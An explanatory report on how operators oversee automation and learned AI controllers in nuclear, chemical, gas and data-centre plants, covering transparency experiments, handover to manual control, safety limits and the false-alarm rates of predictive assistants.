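AI functions make this harder, because retraining a model can change its advice without changing anything else on the screen. The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan sorts possible uses by how much of the decision they leave to people, from software that offers information to software that acts without human intervention. In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper on developing AI systems for nuclear use. They advise developers to apply existing safety engineering principles, consider how people will work with the system, plan for its failures and manage it throughout its life.

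Both documents are general, and neither gives a pass mark for a crew working with an AI adviser or specifies how much retraining should require new crew trials. Writing about modern technologies in general, Savioja asked in 2024 whether existing human factors methods were still suitable for finding threats to human performance.

Much of the Olkiluoto method could be used to test an AI adviser. Its scenarios included the loss of the electronic manual, and a trial of an AI adviser could likewise include the sudden loss of the adviser. The trial would also need scenarios in which the adviser gives plausible but wrong advice, with criteria set beforehand for how soon the crew should notice. The results would apply only to the version of the model that the crews had used.

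## Showing operators what the automation is doing: the Halden transparency experiments

An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs to know both the state of the plant and what the system has been doing. In the Russian drum-separator trial, operators could see the water level and flows but still hesitated when the controller failed, because the display did not show the controller's commands beside these readings. Automation transparency is the degree to which a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

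Researchers at Halden ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators to test displays that show what the automation is doing. The displays helped when the automation ran individual pieces of equipment. They had no clear benefit when it ran the whole plant, and operators using them noticed fewer problems.

### The person kept in reserve

Designers often automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that these include the hardest task, taking over when the automation fails, and that the person responsible for it gets the least practice.

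An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner makes it swing around the target. Operators who have watched a controller do this for years may have lost this skill. If the level swings after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was too large.

The operator also lacks current knowledge of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When a controller fails in the middle of a quiet night, the operator has no such time to prepare.

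Watching the automation more closely is not a realistic remedy. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Plants sometimes made operators log the readings to keep them alert, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer decides faster and from more readings than a person can, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

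Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it, as the controllers in the simulated chemical plant did with the condenser's cooling water. Bainbridge warned that a trend may be beyond control by the time it shows. She recommended that the automation should monitor the readings for unusual movements, and fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them regular simulator practice. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene. Many of the people supervising automated plants in 1983, most of whom have probably retired by now, had once run them manually. Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

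In her paper, she argues from examples and other people's studies, not from an experiment of her own. She identifies what an operator loses but does not measure how much of it a better display can restore.

### Action, reason and forecast

The best-known scheme for designing transparent displays is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues developed for military command and control. An "agent" here is automation that pursues a goal with some independence. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the model has three levels: level 1 covers the automation's goals and proposed actions, level 2 covers its reasoning, and level 3 covers the predicted outcome and its uncertainty.

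Suppose the water level in a steam generator is 50 percent when feedwater pump A stops. The level falls by 6 percentage points a minute, and the reactor will shut down automatically if the level reaches 25 percent. An automatic sequence starts pump B, usually in 90 seconds, though it can take from 60 to 150. Pump C is in reserve and takes just as long to start.

| Level | What the display shows |
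|---|---|
| 1: action and goal | Starting pump B to return the water level to 50% |
| 2: reasons | Pump A stopped because of low oil pressure; pump B is ready |
| 3: forecast and uncertainty | Lowest level about 41%, in 90 seconds; could be 35 to 44% |

An operator with none of this information sees only a falling water level and may start pump C as well. If both pumps then start, the steam generator may get too much water. With level 1, the operator knows that the automation is already responding. With level 2, the operator can check the reason. If pump A's motor is still drawing its normal current, the sequence may have responded to a false signal.

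The forecast shows how long the operator can wait. If pump B never starts, the reactor will shut down after 4 minutes 10 seconds. Pump C might need 150 seconds, so the operator has to start it within the first 100 seconds to be sure of preventing a shutdown. At 100 seconds, pump B may only be slow, but a display that gave the usual 90 seconds without the range would make it look as if pump B had already failed.

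All three lines add to the screen, so transparency alone doesn't make the display more compact. The added information lets operators tell a falling level that the automation is dealing with from one that it isn't. Acting safely on the display still depends on the sensors, because the automation's reasons and forecasts come from the same readings as its actions.

The evidence for Chen's model is thin. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, so the experiments were not all testing the same thing. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted the experiments to include a control condition with none of the three levels. Task performance and trust sometimes improved as the model predicted, but the effects on situation awareness were few and weak,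 and those on workload were mostly insignificant.

### When automation works out of sight

Engineers in some fields use "transparent" in the opposite sense, for technology that works so smoothly that the user doesn't notice it. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a skid without telling the driver how. A display explaining each correction would only distract the driver from steering.

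The same approach contributed to two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. Boeing expected the software to work in the background, and the flight crew manual did not mention it. In both accidents, a faulty sensor set off MCAS during a normal climb, and the pilots struggled to counter software whose operation they could not see.

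Boeing had considered a light that would warn pilots if MCAS failed. The light might not have been enough, because MCAS was working as designed but from a false sensor reading. The pilots needed to know that MCAS was moving the nose (level 1 of Chen's model) and which sensor had triggered it (level 2).

Skraaning and colleagues expect that displaying the inner workings of all the automation in a nuclear plant would almost certainly overload its operators, so they don't conclude that designers should explain everything.

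### Three experiments with nuclear operators

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments on a full-scope simulator. The first two concerned automation that acts on individual components. This includes interlocks, controllers, programs that switch a group of components on or off in a fixed order, and functions that step in when a reading approaches an operating or safety limit. A large plant has many such devices, and a conventional mimic display may show a valve moving without showing which device moved it.

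*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 studies, is most detailed about what these operators saw. The transparent displays marked automatic activity beside the component concerned and had separate pages for following controllers and programs in detail. Operators also received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. They ran the plant themselves and dealt with disturbances.

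The third experiment, from 2009, tested automation that took a nuclear plant from a cold start to 50 percent power and did basic monitoring. The operators watched and stepped in when a system failure interrupted it. The transparent version added two displays showing the current part of the sequence, any alerts, the actions still to come, and past and ongoing activities. Without these displays, operators had to work out what the automation was doing from the plant's readings.

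| Measure | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Whole-plant automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first; better in the second when messages gave causes | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Response to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing abnormal readings | Better | Worse |
| Achieving the scenario's goals | Better | No difference |

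In experiment 3, operators with the extra displays also checked system information less often.

In experiment 1, the messages identified the failed equipment but not the reason, and situation awareness did not improve. In experiment 2, situation awareness improved when the spoken messages gave both. This suggests that the reasons at level 2 matter more than a report of the automation's actions alone, though the comparison is between two separate experiments.

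The experiments also used different measures of situation awareness. In the first two, operators rated their own awareness on a scale called SART. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that such ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. Experiment 3 used the Process Overview Measure. Some of the contrast in the first row of the table may therefore come from this difference in measures.

Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency works for component automation, but that designers should be cautious about extending it to automation that acts like an agent. The caution is justified, but it is less clear that the agent-like automation caused the poor result, because several other things changed along with it. The component displays put much of their information beside the equipment, whereas the whole-plant displays were separate screens that took operators' eyes away from the process.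 The operators' job changed from running the plant to watching it. They were also unfamiliar with automation that controlled a whole plant, and the experiment varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity.

Skraaning and colleagues later cited the 2009 experiment as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from core tasks. The results fit distraction better than overload, because the operators reported no extra workload. An operator reading a list of the automation's next steps is not looking at the condenser pressure. Alternatively, the extra displays may have reassured the operators, so that they saw less need to check the plant themselves.

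A better test would run the same whole-plant automation twice, once with its current step and reasons marked on the ordinary process screens and once with the same information on separate displays. If operators noticed fewer problems only with the separate displays, the layout would be the cause.

### Do people cope worse when more automation fails?

If Bainbridge was right, the more the automation normally does, the worse operators should cope when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies found this pattern. As the degree of automation rose, people did better in routine work and, less consistently, had a lower workload, but they had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack model because taller trees fall harder.

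Jamieson and Skraaning disputed that this applies to complex workplaces. They pointed out that only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. A student who has spent an hour learning a simple simulated process has little knowledge to fall back on when the automation stops, whereas a licensed operator has years of experience.

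In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four simulator studies. In one of them, the 2009 start-up experiment, they searched for moments when the automation had left an operator "out of the loop", or unaware of what was going on. An expert watching each run had pressed a button when the crew seemed to have lost track. The researchers combined these button presses with performance scores, awareness scores, video, simulator logs and interviews. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators were in the loop. After experts had examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

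A more basic problem is how to measure the amount of automation. For a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by how much automation they involved. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how many automatic devices had been active and for how long, but they could justify almost any ranking by choosing a different formula. For example, one long adjustment by a controller counts as more automation than ten short interventions if the formula adds up time, but less if it counts actions.

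The other two studies, both from 2002, compared different degrees of automation in carrying out written procedures:

| | French simulator (EDF) | Halden simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better with more automation | No significant effect |
| Performance after a failure | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Workload | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | No significant effect | Better with more automation |

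Neither study found the predicted decline, and the last result is the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. But that result is fragile. Jamieson and Skraaning report F(3,63) = 2.68 and p = 0.05, right at the usual threshold. They give an effect size of 0.30, which would mean that the degree of automation accounted for 30 percent of the variation. The usual formula gives a much smaller figure:

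**effect size = (3 × 2.68) ÷ (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11**

The same formula reproduces the effect sizes they give for two other results from that experiment, so 0.30 is probably a mistake.

The French study is even weaker evidence about crews. Its participants were mostly engineers, not licensed operators, although a summary table in the same presentation describes them as licensed. They worked alone, and the researchers did not require them to use the computerised procedures. Because participants could ignore the automation, its failure would not have affected them much.

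The simulator studies show that designers can't assume the lumberjack pattern will occur in a control room. Small experiments with varied scenarios can easily miss a real decline, however, so the pattern may still occur there. A plant that automates its procedures should still test how crews cope when the automation stops.

### What counts as an automation failure

Experiments on this question usually need the automation to fail at a chosen moment, and a simple method is to have it give a wrong answer or none at all. Skraaning and Jamieson later objected that such failures are only part of what goes wrong in real plants. They distinguish elementary failures, caused by faults in the automation's own program, hardware, logic or power supply, from systemic failures, caused by how the automation interacts with everything around it.

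When a feedwater controller stops because its processor has crashed, the failure is elementary. The operator can recognise it from a blank display or a valve that no longer moves, and can take over by hand. If the controller instead cuts the feedwater because it receives a false level reading, the failure is systemic. The controller, valve and display all appear to be working, so the operator has no clear reason to take over until they question the sensor. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX failed this way. Systemic failures also occur when two automatic systems work against each other, or when one hides a failing component by compensating for it.

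An experiment that tests only elementary failures may therefore underestimate how hard it is for operators to take over. It may also overestimate the benefit of transparency, since a display of the automation's actions helps when a controller has crashed but can look normal when a sensor is wrong. For a systemic failure, a display needs to show which readings the automation is using and whether independent sensors agree with them.

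The Halden researchers have since run experiments with operators on systemic failures. IFE, the Norwegian institute behind the Halden laboratory, listed the second experiment in its programme for a May 2025 meeting, alongside a talk by Jamieson and Skraaning on rethinking transparency (IFE, 2024). Jamieson had already titled a 2023 keynote "Should Automation Be Transparent? The Answer Isn't Clear" (IFE, 2023).

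### Whether explanations add to the workload

Every extra message takes time to read. If an operator needs 20 seconds to read an 80-word explanation, the steam generator in the feedwater example will lose another 2 percentage points of its level while they read. Reading one such explanation every minute would take up a third of the operator's time.

Most experiments have nevertheless found no increase in workload. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, only two studies found an increase. In one, participants looked at the display for longer stretches when it had additional symbols. In the other, participants rated the work as more demanding, apparently because there was more text to read. The remaining studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

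Extra information can reduce workload by sparing the operator from working out what the automation is doing. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, warn that workload can rise suddenly when something unexpected happens and the operator can't understand the automation's behaviour. A workload rating averaged over a whole session could easily miss a two-minute peak.

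The wider evidence on performance is favourable, but most of it comes from simpler tasks. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and increased both situation awareness and dependence on the automation. Greater dependence helps only when the automation is right. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues note in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) that more transparency can also make people more likely to agree with automated advice, a risk that matters more with AI assistants that recommend actions.

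The kind of explanation also matters. In one of the experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people used an automated aid to judge possible collisions. The aid displayed a confidence estimate with each recommendation, but the estimates brought no benefit. This fits poorly with Chen's model, which includes uncertainty in its highest level. However, a single confidence figure is less useful than the range in the feedwater example, because the operator can't use it to decide what to check or how long to wait. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation.

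In a 2026 experiment by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, people and automation passed tasks back and forth. People's situation awareness was best when they chose when to hand over a task and the display was opaque. Transparency alone did not significantly increase their trust (p = 0.098). Control over the handover may therefore matter as much as an explanation of what the automation is doing.

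These experiments can't establish what a control room crew needs. Of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used participants who were not experts in the task, and only one took place in a nuclear control room. Volunteers who check one recommendation after another have little else to look at, but an operator reading an explanation may miss a change elsewhere in the plant. Experiment 3 at Halden suggests that operators can miss such changes without feeling any busier.

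Automation that has learned its behaviour from data is harder to explain. A feedwater sequence follows conditions that an engineer wrote down, so a display can list the ones that applied. A neural network may have no such conditions to list. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that operators could work with a simplified account of the network's decisions, enough to judge whether they are reasonable. Operators would have to remember that the account is an approximation and may omit whatever actually led to the decision.

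## Learned controllers in chemical plants, a gas plant and data centres

Since 2022, a learned controller has set two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Yokogawa, the control system manufacturer that developed it, has since installed similar controllers at a Saudi gas plant, and in November 2026 it made the technology a standard function of its control system. Operators reportedly watch the controller on the same kind of display as an ordinary control loop. That display shows the valve positions, but not what the controller is optimising or whether its training covered the current conditions.

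Yokogawa and its customers supplied all the performance figures for these plants, so they are company claims.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The plant has to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature upsets the balance.

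Most automatic loops use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which compares one reading with its target and adjusts one valve according to how large the difference is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control uses a mathematical model of the process to set the targets of several such loops. According to Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant had tried both, but neither could manage these two valves, so operators set them by hand.

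Yokogawa's controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each result and gradually learns to favour the actions that score well. The formula for the score is called the reward function. Yokogawa developed its reinforcement learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

Yokogawa (2022) describes how it prepared the trial with the plant's owner at the time, the chemical company JSR:

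1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant from its design information, and the program learned on the simulator.
2. They checked the resulting controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. Experienced operators judged its instructions. At this stage, operators typed the proposed valve settings into the control system themselves.
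3. They connected the controller to the control system, kept the existing interlocks and planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

The controller then ran the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reported that the product met its specification throughout and that "only monitoring was needed".

During the 35 days, one member of the production team got several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. He said they have since become comfortable with it. Colleagues have picked up new techniques by watching it, since it can move both valves at once, which a person can't do.

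As with the twelve crew trials at Olkiluoto, a record without failures would not rule out occasional ones. If failures happen at random, 840 hours without one is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with one every 280 hours on average (a third of the time run), or about every twelve days. A full year without a failure would be consistent with one every four months.

In March 2023 ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's rubber business, officially adopted the controller after running it for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) claims that it cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control, and that it stayed stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. According to a footnote, the 40 percent applies only to the steam the plant used to maintain the liquid level. If that steam were a tenth of the plant's total, total steam use would fall by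 4 percent. Yokogawa gives no figure in tonnes and does not describe a comparison in which the plant alternated between the AI and its operators.

Yokogawa also cites, as evidence of robustness, that the same AI model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. However, its customer story reports that a new, more stable version took over in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both statements can be true if the old version still worked and Yokogawa improved it anyway, but then the new version produced most of the year's good results. Operators should be able to see which version is running, since experience with one doesn't fully carry over to the next.

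### The Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that it had commissioned several learned controllers, which it calls agents, with the Saudi oil company Aramco. The controllers run the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where a liquid called amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas. Steam then heats the amine to drive these gases out, and pumps return the amine to absorb more.

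Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade magazine article, reports preliminary savings of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam and about 5 percent in electricity. It does not give the baseline or the period for these figures. The engineers again trained the controllers on a simulator, then introduced them one part of the unit at a time and left the plant's interlocks in place.

The article also describes FKDPP as working "without predefined models", which is true only in the sense that nobody has to write down the control rule. The simulator is itself a model of the plant, and a controller can learn the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulated amine absorbed hydrogen sulphide faster than real amine does, the controller could learn to circulate too little amine. The operator therefore needs to see how much hydrogen sulphide remains in the treated gas as well as how much steam the plant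 has saved.

Several controllers on one unit can also cause problems in combination. One might reduce the amine flow while another reduces the steam. Either change alone could be harmless, but together they could leave too much hydrogen sulphide in the gas. Separate displays for each controller would not make this obvious.

### A standard block in the control system

Yokogawa put CENTUM R7.02, a version of its control system with built-in AI functions, on sale on 19 November 2026 (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the learned controller runs as a block in the same cabinet computer as the ordinary loops, and that operators follow it from their usual workstation as they would a PID loop. This description of what operators see is less certain, because it comes from a news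 item that AI programs wrote and the site published without human review.

If so, they probably see the measured value, the target, the valve position and whether the loop is in automatic or manual. This is enough for a PID loop because the operator can predict roughly what the valve should do. If the level is above its target, the outlet valve should be opening, and an operator who sees it closing knows to investigate.

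A learned controller that takes in many readings and moves two valves is less predictable than the PID loop. It might close the outlet valve while the level is too high because it has also adjusted the steam and the level is about to fall, or because a sensor has failed. The display looks the same in both cases, so it summarizes the plant's state well but is much less informative than it was for the PID loop.

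The first omission is the controller's objective. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. Yokogawa has not published the one used at Yokkaichi, but a simple version for such a column might be:

**score = −(level error)² − weight × steam flow**

Suppose the controller can either hold the level exactly with 10 tonnes of steam an hour, or let it drift 3 percentage points from the target and use 5 tonnes:

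| Choice | Score if the weight is 1 | Score if the weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the level | −10 | −20 |
| Save steam | −14 | −19 |

The controller holds the level when the weight is 1 and lets it drift when the weight is 2. An operator who sees the level 3 points off target can't tell whether the controller is allowing this. At Yokkaichi the controller works within 5 percent either side of the target, so a 3-point deviation would be normal there. The display could show the current priority and the permitted band in one line, such as "saving steam, level allowed between 45 and 55".

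The display also needs to show when the plant has left the conditions covered in training. Yokogawa claims that its controller can handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent", but does not say how far. Checking each reading against its range in the training data would catch some cases but miss unfamiliar combinations of readings. Suppose the simulator covered air temperatures from −5 to 35 °C and feed rates from 80 to 120 tonnes an hour, but every run with a high feed rate was in warm weather. A feed rate of 120 tonnes an hour at −5 °C would pass both checks, although the controller had never trained on the two together. The statistics used for fault detection, T² and Q, are suited to finding such combinations. Such a warning would show only that the conditions were unfamiliar, since a controller can perform well outside its training range and badly inside it.

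The controller's confidence is harder to display because a valve setting doesn't come with a probability. Engineers could train five versions of the controller and compare the settings they propose. If they propose 40, 41, 40, 42 and 41 percent, the setting is probably what the training supports. The operator should be ready to take over if they propose settings as far apart as 20, 38, 45, 60 and 71 percent. But five versions trained on the same faulty simulator could agree on a wrong setting.

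Yokogawa listed "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP in 2022 without describing what an operator would see. R7.02 reportedly shows the weight of each input, but for a different function, AI Estimation, which calculates a concentration or product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. Yokogawa also plans for later versions to show operators future scenarios and early signs of trouble. Adding such information to the loop's own display would be safer than putting it on separate screens, given that operators at Halden noticed fewer problems when they had extra displays about the automation.

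### How limits contain a wrong action

Plants don't rely on operators alone to catch a bad valve setting. Suppose 60 cubic metres of liquid an hour enter the bottom of a column, and the outlet valve, half open, lets the same amount out. The level is at 50 percent, and each percentage point corresponds to 0.1 cubic metres. A software fault then makes the learned controller order the outlet valve shut. A plant could contain the error as follows:

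1. The control system accepts only settings between 40 and 60 percent open, so it replaces the order to shut the valve with 40 percent.
2. It also limits the speed of change to 2 percentage points a minute, so the valve takes five minutes to get there.
3. If the orders stay outside the limits for a set time, or the controller stops responding, the control system switches it off and hands over to conventional control or to the operator.
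4. An alarm sounds when the level reaches 70 percent.
5. An interlock stops the feed at 90 percent.

If the flow through the valve is proportional to its opening, and neither the handover nor the operator corrects the valve, the first two limits make a large difference:

| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 70% | After 2 minutes | After 12½ minutes |
| Interlock at 90% | After 4 minutes | After 22½ minutes |
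| Time to respond to the alarm | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |

But the limits don't make the action right. The valve setting of 40 percent is permitted, and the column still fills.

Limits can also block a correct action. If the feed rises to 90 cubic metres an hour, the controller should open the valve to 75 percent, but the control system holds it at 60 percent. The level then climbs by 3 points a minute and reaches the interlock in about 13 minutes. An operator who sees only "valve 60%" may blame the controller. The display should show both figures, such as "75 ordered, 60 allowed", so the operator knows to widen the limit or reduce the feed.

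Limiting commands also doesn't help if the valve doesn't respond to them. At Milford Haven the outlet valve had stuck shut, so a better command would not have helped. The interlock also needs its own level sensor, because if it shares one with the controller and the alarm, a single stuck reading can make all three fail.

How well these layers work may also affect which legal rules apply. According to Le Fil IA, the European Union's AI Act does not list chemical plants and refineries among the sites whose AI safety components count as high-risk. Even at the sites it does list, such as gas and electricity supply, a system that only optimises or automates is exempt unless its failure would endanger health or safety. How an AI block that moves valves is classified would therefore depend on each site's risk analysis. An owner could argue that a reliable, independent interlock would keep a failure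 from being dangerous, but this argument would be weak if the interlock shared a sensor with the controller.

### Handing control back

The staff at Yokkaichi say that if things go wrong they can "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation" (DCS is the distributed control system). For many loops this would mean switching to a PID controller. The control system can make that switch smooth by continually matching the PID controller's output to the valve position while the AI controls the valve. Without this matching, if the PID controller had calculated 55 percent while the valve stood at 40, the valve would jump by 15 points at handover.

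At Yokkaichi, however, PID control could not manage these valves, so normal operation presumably means an operator setting them by hand again. Bainbridge's warning about lost skill applies here. The operators who took over during the 2022 trial would have been adjusting the valves themselves until a few weeks before, but someone who joined the plant in 2024 may never have done so in bad weather. Masataka Masutani, who runs production technology at ENEOS Materials, gives the retirement of experienced staff as one reason for adopting the AI, but retirement also removes the people best able to take over from it at short notice. The regular practice that Bainbridge recommended would help keep manual control usable as a fallback.

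When the controller switches off, the operator needs to know at once what has happened, which valves now need attention and how much time is left:

**time left = (interlock limit − present level) ÷ rate of rise**

In the example above, suppose the control system waits ten minutes before switching off a controller whose orders are outside the limits. By then the level has reached 65 percent and is rising by 2 points a minute, so the interlock will stop the feed in 12½ minutes. A useful message would be: "AI control off at 14:32, orders outside limits. Outlet valve in manual, holding at 40%. Level 65% and rising. Feed stops in about 12 minutes."

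The words "holding at 40%" matter because control systems commonly leave a valve in its last position when a controller stops. This is reasonable after a computer crash, when that position was probably a good one. Here the valve's last position is causing the problem, and an operator who assumed that switching off the AI had made the plant safe would let the column keep filling. The screen should also show the last half hour of valve movements, because the column may still be responding to them, and mark any reading that the sensor checks flag as doubtful.

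A shorter wait would give the operator more time but would also switch off the controller for brief, harmless excursions. Frequent false handovers would tire operators, who might start switching the controller back on without looking for the cause.

The phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest that operators weren't sure they were allowed to stop the controller. A five-minute call uses up much of the extra time the limits give them. The display or the written procedure should state that any operator may stop the controller without asking.

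### Google's data centres

Before the Yokkaichi trial, Google had already put a learned system in control of cooling at several data centres. From 2016 the system had only recommended settings to the operators, but in August 2018 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind announced that it was now applying them directly. A data centre is easier to control than a chemical plant, but Google's safeguards were more explicit than those Yokogawa has described.

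Every five minutes, the system took a snapshot of the cooling equipment from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use. The system discarded combinations that broke the operators' safety limits or had low-confidence predictions, then chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen settings against a second set of limits before applying them. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, which returned the site to its conventional automatic rules.

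Google claimed that savings in cooling energy grew from about 12 percent to about 30 percent over the first nine months. It acknowledged that the narrow limits gave up some savings for safety. As at Yokkaichi, the system surprised its operators. It used cold winter weather to produce colder water than usual.

Google's fallback was stronger than Yokkaichi's because conventional rules could already run the cooling without a person. Google's five-minute cycle suits equipment that warms up slowly, but in the column example without limits, the interlock would stop the feed after four minutes, before the next snapshot.

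In 2022, DeepMind reported smaller energy savings, of about 9 and 13 percent, from trials at two other sites with the building equipment company Trane. These results are a reason not to assume that 30 percent is typical, though they don't disprove the earlier figure, because the buildings and the comparisons differed. Some of the original project's engineers later founded Phaidra, which sells learned controllers for data centres and industrial plants.

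### Where nuclear reactors stand

American nuclear plants had not gone nearly as far by 2026. They used AI mainly to handle documents, of which a plant accumulates millions over its life. At Diablo Canyon in California, for example, the utility PG&E introduced a program from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search technical records. Such a program can still do harm if it returns an outdated procedure, but a person reads the result before anyone changes anything in the plant.

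Researchers at Purdue University in Indiana run tests closer to the reactor itself. Their research reactor, PUR-1, has fully digital instruments and controls, which makes its data easy to collect. They have trained programs to detect replayed signals, which are old readings that an attacker sends to the control room in place of current ones. A replayed reading looks even healthier to an operator than a frozen one because it fluctuates normally.

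PUR-1 produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, whereas a large power reactor produces more than 3,000 megawatts, or about 300,000 times as much. PUR-1 also needs very little cooling after it shuts down. So although researchers can use it to test whether a program interprets real reactor signals correctly, they cannot use it to test whether a crew could take over from a learned controller in time to keep a power reactor cool.

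## AI assistants that predict alarms, recommend actions and summarise the plant

An AI assistant displays a forecast, a recommended action or a written summary, and the operator decides what to do about it. Unlike a learned controller, it usually doesn't move valves itself. Refineries and chemical plants were using or trying such assistants by late 2026, but trade reports describe the successes without giving error rates.

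In a controlled experiment, AI guidance helped people respond faster to two fairly simple faults. It made almost no difference during an alarm flood.

### Twelve minutes' warning at Port Arthur

TotalEnergies and Honeywell are testing an assistant on the delayed coking unit of the Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The unit heats the heaviest part of the crude oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The coke collects in a drum, and operators switch to another drum when the first is full, so conditions in the unit keep changing.

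Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant combines the site's past data with current readings to warn operators before an alarm sounds. BIC Magazine reports that the assistant successfully forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives a shorter average of 5 to 10 minutes for pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. The figures may cover different sites or periods.

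Twelve extra minutes would be valuable. If an alarm gives an operator exactly the ten minutes needed to stop a tank from overflowing, the extra warning would more than double that time. But twelve minutes is the average of five warnings, which may have varied widely. Warnings of 2, 3, 5, 20 and 30 minutes, for example, also average 12, and the three shortest would be of little use.

Neither report gives the number of events the assistant missed, the number of false forecasts or the length of the pilots. False forecasts are also hard to count once operators act on them. If an operator reduces the heat after a forecast and no alarm follows, the action may have prevented the alarm, or the forecast may have been false. A plant can avoid this problem by first running the assistant for a few months with its forecasts hidden from the operators, then comparing them with the alarms that occurred.

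### Eleven false forecasts for each true one

Forecasts of rare events can be mostly wrong even when the assistant seems accurate. Suppose an event occurs in one of every 1,000 ten-minute windows, or about once a week. The assistant forecasts 90 percent of events, and also gives a false forecast in 1 percent of the windows without one. In 1,000 windows it produces:

**true forecasts = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9**

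**false forecasts = 999 × 0.01 = 9.99**

That is about 11 false forecasts for each true one, so an operator who sees a forecast has only an 8 percent chance of seeing the event follow. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False forecasts per true one | Forecasts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56 | 2% |
| 1% | 11 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

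Detecting more events would barely reduce the proportion of forecasts that are false. An assistant that caught every event but kept the 1 percent false-alarm rate would still give ten false forecasts for each true one. The five successes at Port Arthur could have been accompanied by no false forecasts or by about 55.

If each forecast takes five minutes to check, eleven false ones take an operator less than an hour a week, which may be worthwhile if the twelfth prevents a fire. But operators who have found the last eleven to be wrong may not check the twelfth.

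Designers can raise the threshold for a forecast, but the assistant will then miss more events. *Pre-arrival OCC decision support for aircraft turnaround coordination*, which describes an assistant for airline operations staff, recommends starting from the number of alerts a person can handle in a shift. More alerts than that would become another alarm flood. The airline assistant rated 370 of 1,000 deliberately stressful test cases as critical. The paper warns against treating this as a normal rate, but the result shows why thresholds also need to be set using ordinary days.

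### From advice to action

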